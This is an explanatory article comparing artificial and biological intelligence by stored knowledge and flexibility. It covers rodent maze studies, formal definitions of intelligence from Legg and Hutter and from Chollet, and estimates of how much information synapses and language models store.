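# Comparing artificial and biological intelligence by stored knowledge and flexible use

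## What is being compared

People compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with humans and other animals mainly by knowledge and flexibility. Knowledge is how much information a system holds and can use. Flexibility is how well it changes its behaviour, or reuses what it knows, when the rules, goals or setting change. A system can do very well on one and poorly on the other. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next) and a laboratory rat illustrate the difference.

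A language model can answer questions on thousands of subjects. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) tried to record the knowledge stored in one of these models. They prompted it for short factual statements about one topic, then about each person, place or thing those statements mentioned, and so on. This produced 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. Human checkers compared 200 of them with evidence from the web and judged 94.5% to be true.

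A rat has no such stock of facts, but it can learn an unfamiliar maze from reward alone. In *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system*, researchers put thirsty rats at the start of a maze and left a little water at the goal. They expected a rat to run quickly to the water after 15 to 30 rewarded attempts. They excluded rats that never learned the maze, so this range applies only to those that did.

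Mice in a different maze needed even less. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which gave water, and left the mouse alone overnight. All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. After about ten rewards, on average, they could reach it efficiently, which takes six correct decisions in a row, each among three options. But learning speed depends heavily on the task, and a mouse typically needs many weeks and thousands of trials to master the simple two-choice tasks that neuroscientists often set.

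### Stored, accessible and flexibly used information

Discussions of AI often conflate stored information, accessible information and flexibility. Stored information is what a brain or model retains from experience or training. Researchers count it in facts or in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The mouse's route to water contains very little information by this measure, since its six three-way choices come to about 9.5 bits, which Rosenberg and colleagues round to ten. Accessible information is the part of the store that the system can produce or use when a task requires it. Flexibility concerns what the system can do with that information when circumstances change.

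Psychologists have long studied the gap between what people have stored in memory and what they can retrieve. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, played word lists to 929 high-school students. The lists gave category names, each followed by one or more words from that category, such as "bomb" and "cannon" under weapons. Half the students then wrote the words they could recall on blank lines, and the other half wrote them on sheets with the category names printed on them. For a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the printed names raised recall by 19.8 words (126%), from about 16 to about 36. Nobody had heard the list a second time, so the extra words must have been in memory already. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated from word-association norms that lucky guesses, such as writing "bomb" after seeing "weapons" without remembering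 it, explained very little of the difference. Koriat (2000) makes the general claim that people store far more than they can retrieve at any one moment, which is why an acquaintance's name can escape someone today and come back later.

Language models show a similar gap. A model may correctly name the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the facts a model has encoded from those it can recall.

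*GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for drawing up such lists from any model, treats the 38.4 million statements as a lower bound on what the model holds, because the wording of a prompt affects what comes out. The total also depends on the counting rules. An earlier list, in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), contains 100 million statements drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. But the earlier lists of this kind mostly identified things by name alone, so New York City and The Big Apple could count as two places. Each total therefore shows how much one method extracted, rather than how much the model stores.

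A system can also have access to information but be able to use it in only one way. After 1,380 seconds in the maze, one of Rosenberg's mice suddenly began collecting water five times as often. It did not begin to make frequent long, direct runs to the water from other parts of the maze until 2,070 seconds, and that change was just as abrupt. By then the mouse may have learned more about the maze or begun to use the same memory more freely, and its movements fit both explanations. Changing the maze is a more direct test. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* reports that eight mice were trained on four layouts in succession and took fewer wasted steps with practice in each one. This is good evidence that they could relearn, but weaker evidence about how much they carried over from one layout to the next.

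### How models and animals hold information

A language model is a neural network, which is made of connected units that do simple arithmetic. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Training changes these numbers until the network predicts its training text well. Any facts the model retains are spread across many parameters, so an engineer can't look up an entry for Budapest. Developers normally freeze the parameters when training ends, so later conversations don't change them. Researchers are working on exceptions. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports on one by Ying Wang and co-workers, a "world model" for planning actions that can respond during use when, for example, an object weighs less than expected.

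New information can still reach a frozen model through its context window, the text or other input the model can consider at once. A user can paste in a report, or a program can feed back the results of the last few moves in a maze, and the model's output will reflect that information while it stays in the window. Some of what looks like learning in a language model happens entirely within this window. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) gave language models rodent tasks with little information beyond reward signals, and also let each model carry forward up to 500 characters of its own notes as a kind of working memory.

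A model with a search engine can use information that it does not store, and it is not obvious whether a tester should give it credit for that. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities). It recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because a bare model's results would not represent the system that people actually use. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues concede that it is odd for a model's measured intelligence to rise with the software around it, as if a calculator made its user more intelligent. Any score therefore describes a model together with its test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, memory aids and input format that the tester chose.

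An animal's brain keeps learning throughout life, so it has no equivalent of the end of training. It stores information largely in its synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to each other, and experience keeps strengthening some and weakening others. A mouse in a maze changes its memory of the maze while using it. The brain also has working memory, which McDermott and Roediger's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* describes as keeping information in mind briefly while working on it. Their example is a person multiplying 24 by 17 without paper.

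Working memory and the context window both hold the material currently in use, but they differ greatly in size. A context window can hold a whole book word for word, whereas *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists a very limited working memory among the weaknesses of human thought, along with how quickly people forget facts and lose skills.

Humans make up for much of this by consulting written sources and other people. Someone who cannot remember a drug dose can look it up or ask a pharmacist. If a test gives the model a search engine but gives the person nothing, the scores will partly reflect access to the search engine.

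Even with mice, finding out where a memory is stored takes an experiment. Rosenberg's mice might have left a scent trail to the water, in which case the route would have been stored on the maze floor and not in the brain. To test this, the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees. Three of four mice went to the correct water port on their first entry, and the fourth got there after one visit to the place where a trail would have led. All four visited that place more often than before the rotation, so cues on the maze had some influence, but the mice did not depend on them.

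### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallized ability, a distinction close to the one between flexibility and knowledge. Brown (2016) reprints his definitions in *Hebb and Cattell*. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old; it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which fluid ability first produced but which can now operate without it. In current usage, crystallized intelligence means accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence means reasoning on new problems.

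A puzzle from Cattell's student John Horn can be solved with either stored knowledge or flexible reasoning. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has studied algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x*, write *x* + ½(100 − *x*) × 2, and get 100. A child who hasn't studied algebra may notice that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the patients must average one shoe each, however many have one leg.

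Much of the theory came from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who tested patients in Montreal after brain surgery in the late 1930s. One man's score on a standard intelligence test rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons operated on both his frontal lobes. Another patient scored high on language tests but completely failed one of the non-language tests. Hebb came to think that a person may need intellectual power to arrive at a superior response the first time, but not necessarily to keep producing it. Cattell acknowledged in print that Hebb had independently stated two thirds of the theory. Hebb was also developing an intelligence test for rats in those years, so the two concepts developed closely alongside animal testing.

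Crystallized and fluid intelligence only partly match knowledge and flexibility. Crystallized intelligence roughly corresponds to accessible information, but it also includes skills such as reading, and nobody measures it in bits. It does not include information that a person stores but cannot reach. Fluid intelligence is narrower than flexibility because it concerns reasoning, while a rat that finds water by trial and error is flexible in a way that a paper puzzle would not measure. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, with learning, memory and reasoning as separate entries. They place cognitive flexibility under executive functions, along with planning and the ability to hold back a response.

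A bigger problem is that Cattell was describing how people acquire their abilities. In his account, a person's crystallized ability comes from earlier use of fluid ability, so a large stock of skill is evidence of an ability to learn. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference does not hold for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general abilities to learn it, but programmers can build the skill directly into a chess program.

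### Skill and adaptability in AI research

Chollet also finds Cattell's distinction in the history of AI research. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. Researchers who shared this view tried to encode human skills as rules and human knowledge in databases, and until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often left out learning. The rival view, that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 paper. It received little attention until machine learning revived in the 1980s, and by the late 2010s it dominated the field.

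Chollet complained in 2019 that researchers who talked about general learning still measured progress by beating people at particular games. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a known task if they use enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed a formal measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills instead.

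The example is dated, since current language models handle a far wider range of tasks than any game-playing program, but the objection is less so. If a model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include close variants of any published test question, which is why Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep their questions private.

### Reasons for the comparison, and the lack of a single score

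The most practical reason for comparing AI with people is to judge what AI can do. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a clear way to measure general ability, people underestimate and oversell current tools, and policymakers have little to base decisions on. A capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, is hard to interpret without a human result for comparison.

Forecasters also rely on the comparison when they predict that AI will pass from below human level to far above it, because such predictions assume a scale that includes humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially makes no sense unless one can at least rank intelligences along a line. Other researchers make the comparison mainly because they are curious about minds. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist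 Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and says that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

No accepted index combines knowledge and flexibility, partly because they are measured in different units. Adding a count of facts to a count of the trials an animal needs to learn a maze requires deciding how many facts equal one trial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that any formula combining results on many kinds of task into one number needs weights, and that for every set of weights there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting a profile, which shows for each of their ten faculties what share of a sample of adults the system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* gives OpenAI's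 GPT-5 a single score of 57%, but the profile behind that score is probably more informative. It shows that GPT-5 is proficient in knowledge-intensive domains and badly deficient in long-term memory storage, much as one would expect of a system whose parameters stop changing when training ends.

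## Formal definitions of intelligence meant for any system

Several researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of intelligence broad enough to cover a rat, a person and a computer program. They disagree most about how to treat stored knowledge. It raises a system's score in some formulas, lowers it in one, and in others affects the score only through the results it produces. Most of these measures are hard or impossible to calculate, so comparisons of real animals with real AI systems are rare.

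### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) they condensed these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is whatever acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, which may be as small as a game of tic-tac-toe. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well it is doing. The agent is not told the goal and has to work it out from the rewards, as a rat does when an experimenter trains it with food.

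The longer version of the work, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives a simple game as an example. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and switches to guessing zero or two.

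Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
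- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on one chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has about one millionth.
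- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights must be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Anyone who marks 10 as correct is assuming that the simpler rule is better.

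In this sense, a simple environment can be hard and a complex one easy. For example, an environment with a very elaborate structure could give the full reward whatever the agent did, so even an agent that did nothing would succeed in it.

An agent's score depends mostly on its flexibility. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but Legg and Hutter conclude that its score would be very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. *Universal Intelligence* adds that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. A much cruder program can earn reward in more environments than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter describe one that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. It takes the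 action that looks best 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This program would beat a purely random agent in almost every environment, so one can rank the two without calculating either score.

The formula has no separate term for stored knowledge. An agent that starts with the right information gets at least as much reward as one that has to find it, and slightly more if searching reduces reward. But knowledge of the actual world would hardly affect the total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on performance in the rest. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of plain text. The exact figure depends on the reference machine, but an environment where it helps to know where Oasis played its first gig would presumably need a far longer program. The 38.4 million statements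 that Hu and colleagues extracted from a language model would therefore add very little to its score, even if they were all true.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

The sum has infinitely many terms, and its weights are incomputable. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general procedure can always identify them. Legg and Hutter suggested using a computable measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. They did not score a person. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wrote that experiments would be needed to find out how well people do in more complex ones.

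The choice of reference machine can affect how two agents rank, because a short program on one machine may be a long one on another. Changing the machine alters each K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as both machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined what happens without that proviso. For any fixed policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. Someone can design a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and so dominates the sum. An agent that always presses the left button then scores close to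 the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but its score on a different machine can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one for an honest test, but the theory has no rule for excluding them. Leike and Hutter note that researchers have looked for a natural choice of machine without finding one. Their result is a precise case of the broader objection that no weighting of tasks is neutral. It seems fair to say that Υ clearly states what general ability would mean but could not settle whether a mouse is more intelligent than a language model.

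### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. In his view, a measure of intelligence must refer to a stated range of tasks, and the only range that people can meaningfully assess at present is the one that matters to humans. His formula is long, but he gives a schematic version. For each task, the system's contribution is

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

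The full measure averages this quantity over the tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one. Skill is the level of performance the system reaches after training. The other three terms are fractions of the information in a solution, and Chollet measures that information by the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant and new information that it receives while learning. In a lesson of 100 steps, only the first ten count as experience for a fast learner that has absorbed everything it needs by then, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs every step.

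Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the system cannot get from its starting state or from the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The very short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both examples but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one is longer, but it labels the new point correctly. If the shortest training solution still works in the test, the task has a generalization difficulty of zero and contributes nothing to the score.

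In an invented example, two systems with priors of 0.2 both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A third system also needs experience of 0.3, but its developer has built in most of the answer, giving it priors of 0.7. The built-in knowledge raises the denominator to 1 and limits the numerator to 0.3, because at most 0.3 of the solution is left to generalize to, so the score cannot exceed 0.3.

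Stored knowledge counts against a system only where it helps with the task, because Chollet's definition of priors includes only relevant information. A large store of irrelevant facts carries just a small penalty for the effort of indexing and searching it. For example, a language model solving a maze would be marked down if its training text included solutions to similar mazes, but not for knowing about British pop groups.

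Applying the formula to a language model also requires deciding what the learner is. Chollet separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. In his example of game-playing AI, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is its product. If the training algorithm is the learner, a language model's entire training text is a potential source of experience. An evaluator could instead treat the finished model as a learner that picks up new tasks from examples in its context window, and then whatever it retained from training counts as priors. In both cases the relevant information goes in the denominator, as does a person's schooling if the evaluator counts from birth.

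For a fair comparison, Chollet wants the two systems to be able to learn the same tasks, to reach the same fixed level of skill and to start with similar priors. The evaluator then compares how much experience each one used. He proposes basing the shared priors on the knowledge psychologists think people are born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Other species also have much of this knowledge through evolution. Rosenberg's mice presumably started with useful assumptions about space, so the ten or so rewards they needed in their maze don't fully account for what they learned.

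Under Chollet's measure, a specialist who solves a familiar problem at once gets little or no credit, while a beginner who slowly works it out may get more. Chollet accepts this odd-looking result because he regards skill and intelligence as different things. He also says that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do a particular task well. For example, a hospital choosing software to read X-rays would have little reason to prefer the more efficient learner to the more accurate one.

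Chollet did not calculate his formula for any person, animal or program. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it relies on shortest programs, so it is incomputable. He also acknowledges that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He designed the ARC puzzles as a practical test of the same idea.

### Intelligence as prediction

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez criticizes Legg and Hutter's definition for its use of reward. Suppose two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and form the same good plan, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A reward-based measure would rate the stronger agent as more intelligent. Gamez also notes that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, though success at either has little to do with intelligence.

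He proposes to measure how accurately a system predicts. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, which the evaluator compares with the probabilities of what actually happens. An exact match scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores 0. The evaluator adds up these scores over all the situations the system can tell apart, then reduces the total if the predictions are easy to compress, so that trivial predictions score low. A further correction prevents a system from doubling its score by making the same predictions in two nearly identical environments.

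Different systems sense different things, so Gamez compares each system's predictions with its own later internal states. For example, a dog can make right or wrong predictions about smells that a person never notices, and it would make no sense to score the person on those smells.

In this scheme, stored knowledge counts towards a system's intelligence. Gamez calls the total "crystallized intelligence" and defines fluid intelligence as the rate at which that total changes. He measured both in a simulated agent in several mazes. The agent could turn left or right, jump forward, and sense its own square and the squares ahead and to either side. It gave every outcome the same probability when it had no experience of a move. Gamez first switched its learning off and had it try every move from every position to establish the true probabilities. He then switched learning on and tracked both scores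 as the agent explored.

The experiment showed that a computer can calculate the two quantities for a small system. It did not involve an animal or an AI system in practical use. Gamez's definition of fluid intelligence differs from Cattell's, who meant a capacity that a person keeps while not using it. Under Gamez's definition, an agent that has finished learning a maze has a fluid score of zero until something changes, even if it could learn another maze very quickly.

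Gamez identifies two further problems. The first is that a system could create thousands of internal counters that go up by one at each step, predict them perfectly and so get an undeservedly large score. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment. The second is deciding which states of a brain or a computer are predictions. One could describe a brain in terms of single neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves, and the score may depend on the choice.

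### Intelligence as adaptability

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, defines intelligence in terms of adaptability and concludes that the answer is largely yes. He describes any system as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. In an AI system, people engineer the lower layers, which stay fixed during use, so only the top can adapt. Bennett compares this to an inflexible bureaucracy. Living things delegate adaptation down the stack, roughly as army commanders set an aim and leave the method to the soldiers on the spot. His main theorem, the Law of the Stack, holds that the higher layers can be adaptable only if the lower ones are adaptable enough.

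A result in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), which Bennett co-wrote, explains why he associates adaptability with leaving options open. Suppose a policy works on every case so far, and ten possible outputs have not yet come up. A larger task then makes a random subset of those ten correct. The policy still works only if it allows every output in that subset. The probability of this is 2⁸/2¹⁰, or one in four, for a policy that allows eight of the ten, and 2⁵/2¹⁰, or one in 32, for a policy that allows five. The policy that rules out least is therefore the most likely to generalize. This assumes that every subset is equally likely, which amounts to knowing nothing about how the larger task relates to the smaller one.

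In Bennett's account, intelligence depends on how much a system's commitments leave open and how many of its layers can change. Stored facts do not count in themselves. Bennett's conclusion is therefore about the structure of two kinds of system, and it does not predict how any particular animal would compare with any particular model on a task.

### Search efficiency

The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* shows adaptation well below the level of the whole animal. When researchers keep these worms in a barium chloride solution, their heads degenerate within about three days. Most then grow complete new heads that tolerate the barium by day 37. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones.

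Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use this case to illustrate their own measure, search efficiency. They divide the effort blind search would need to solve a problem by the effort the organism uses, then take the base-10 logarithm. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient.

For the worm, they assume that a solution requires the right change in ten of the 2,700 transcripts. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives a score of about 21. An amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food scores about 2, because a random walk would eventually cover the same short distance.

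The difference between 21 and 2 reflects the size of the search space far more than anything about the two organisms. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that a score is meaningful only for a well-defined problem and is only as good as its random baseline. They call their assumptions for the worm very conservative. But if three transcripts had to change instead of ten, the same calculation would give a score of about 3. Nobody knows how many transcripts have to change, so the worm's score of 21 is not very informative.

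Search efficiency also does not separate knowledge from flexibility. A worm that inherited the right response would score the same as one that discovered it. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose barium partly because flatworms would not typically have encountered it during their evolution, which makes an inherited response less likely. They did not score any AI system, although the definition would allow it.

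### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, scored people, other animals and AI systems. They treat "general intelligence" as a combination of capability, which is how far a system gets as tasks become harder, and generality, which is how consistently it solves tasks up to that level.

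Both measures require a difficulty rating for each task. The evaluator plots the share of tasks that the system solves at each level of difficulty, and capability is the area under this curve. Spread, the inverse of generality, depends on where the successes lie:

spread = √((2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability) × capability)

Suppose there are 100 tasks, spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 100. Agent A solves only the 60 easiest. Agent B solves 60 spread evenly across the range of difficulty. Agent C solves only the 60 hardest.

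| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread | Normalized generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 60 easiest | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | +1 |
| B: 60% at every level | 60 | 60 | 50 | about 49 | 0 |
| C: the 60 hardest | 60 | 60 | 70 | about 69 | −1 |

All three agents would score 60% on an ordinary test, but agent A is far more predictable. Knowing its capability, we can predict that it will solve a task of difficulty 40 and fail one of difficulty 80. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on either task. Unlike a factor from an intelligence test, the result does not depend on how other test-takers performed, as long as the difficulty ratings come from the tasks themselves.

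In one comparison, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Most of the people had higher generality than many of the programs. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable because they solved some difficult series of that kind, but they failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

Another comparison used results from 1,472 people, five macaques and six artificial neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. People came first on both capability and generality, and one network came second on both. On the easiest pictures, people and monkeys always scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no network always did. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92 in this test, though Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the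 narrow range of difficulty may have caused that.

In a third case, a set of simple trial-and-error learning tasks, a basic learning algorithm had about the same capability as people and higher generality. Across all their data, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that humans tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. Those systems were mostly image classifiers, game-playing programs and small special-purpose programs, so the finding may not apply to current language models.

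The results also depend on how the evaluator rates difficulty. In one test, ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. The researchers treated a larger number of smells as harder, and most of the rats had low generality because their success hardly depended on that number. The rats may be erratic at this task, but it is at least as likely that something other than the number of smells makes it hard for them. A test on 419 programs that classify iris flowers shows this dependence more directly, because a different program came out as the most general when the researchers changed their definition of a difficult flower.

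A system can have perfect generality in this sense without being flexible. A program that had a memorized answer to every easy task and no other abilities would have perfect generality, but it would fail if the rules changed. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the metric uses only results, not how the system acquired its abilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only abilities that their subjects already had. They say the metric could also cover the ability to learn if evaluators rated each learning task by how much help and information the learner received and which earlier skills the task required. They write that working out such ratings would take years of research.

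## Estimates of how much brains and language models store

Most of these definitions give a language model little or no credit for storing many facts, but its large store of facts is often what first impresses people. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods for training neural networks, said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had at most a trillion. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 nevertheless had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, and suggested that the models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

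Checking this claim requires expressing both stores in bits. For language models, researchers divide the amount of information a model can be shown to have learned by its number of parameters. For brains, some researchers have estimated how much information the synapses could hold, while others have measured how much people remember. The synapse estimates are about 400,000 times as large as the memory estimates, so the comparison with language models depends heavily on which is used.

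### The capacity of synapses

Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the branches (dendrites) through which a nerve cell receives signals. A spine with a larger head generally forms a stronger synapse, so head size can store information. How much it can store depends on how many sizes the brain can set reliably. Two equally common sizes would give one bit per synapse, and 16 would give four bits.

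Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to count these sizes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat tissue from a region called CA1, about six thousandths of a millimetre across. In ten places, a single axon (the fibre that carries signals away from a nerve cell) formed two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had the same sender and receiver, so they shared a history of activity. If experience set the strength of synapses with perfect precision, the two would be the same size, so any difference between them indicates how imprecise the process is.

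Bartol and colleagues found that the head volumes in a typical pair differed little, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, it was 0.39. The largest head in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. They calculated how many sizes would fit into that range if each size varied by 8.3% and an observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. The range fit 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

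Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same tissue with a method that needs no such threshold. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and started a new bin whenever a head differed from the smallest one in the current bin by more than the typical difference within a pair, which they put at a coefficient of variation of 0.12, or about 19% in volume. This produced 24 bins. If all 24 sizes were equally common, each synapse would store log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Because some sizes were more common than others (the fullest bin contained 36 spines), the estimate falls to 4.1 bits.

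The newer method is much less sensitive to unusual spines. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from an older data set, the number of sizes counted by their method rose from 24 to 25, while the number counted by the 2015 method rose from 26 to 39. The sample is still small, since ten pairs of spines determined the width of every bin, and the standard error on the number of sizes is 5.4. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the estimate in bits, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of sizes. With 19 sizes the upper figure would be about 4.2 bits, and with 29 it would be about 4.9.

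The choice of brain region makes a bigger difference. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* applied the same method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and found only five distinct spine sizes, or 2 bits. The researchers then induced long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses that many neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. Within 30 minutes there were ten distinct sizes, or 3 bits, and the change lasted at least two hours. A synapse's capacity can therefore change, and an estimate from one region can't be applied to the whole hippocampus or the whole brain.

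Other methods also give lower figures. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across a range of mammalian brains. For spine volumes in the rat hippocampus, it reports 2.7 to 2.8 bits. It attributes the gap between this figure and the higher estimates to differences in how information is calculated.

A result from the mouse visual cortex is harder to reconcile with the 4.1-bit figure. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports a map of the connections between nerve cells of one type, in which two components described synapse size well. One was binary (small or large), and the other varied continuously. Two synapses between the same pair of cells tended to share the binary component but not the continuous one. If a shared history of activity affects only the binary component,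 each of these synapses stores about one bit of experience, and the remaining variation may be mostly random fluctuation.

The information in a synapse also differs from the information a brain can retrieve from it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* contrasts an ideal observer, who could inspect every synapse, with a network of nerve cells that has to retrieve memories through its own signals. The network's usable capacity may be much lower. On the other hand, counting synapse sizes leaves out the information in where a synapse grows, since a cell may have many possible places to form a new one.

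Synapses may also store information jointly. Fan and Mysore, in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, analysed a theoretical network that stores patterns and found that all its synapses together encode more about the patterns than the sum of what each encodes alone. Studying synapses separately could therefore understate how much a network has learned. But joint encoding doesn't raise the storage limit, because the sizes of a group of synapses can't hold more information than the sum of their individual capacities.

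### How much people remember

In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle (1988) objects to counting synapses because the brain is highly redundant, so nobody knows how many of its synapses contribute to memory. Merkle summarises a different approach from a 1986 article by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who treated memory as a kind of telephone line from the past to the future and measured the information that came out.

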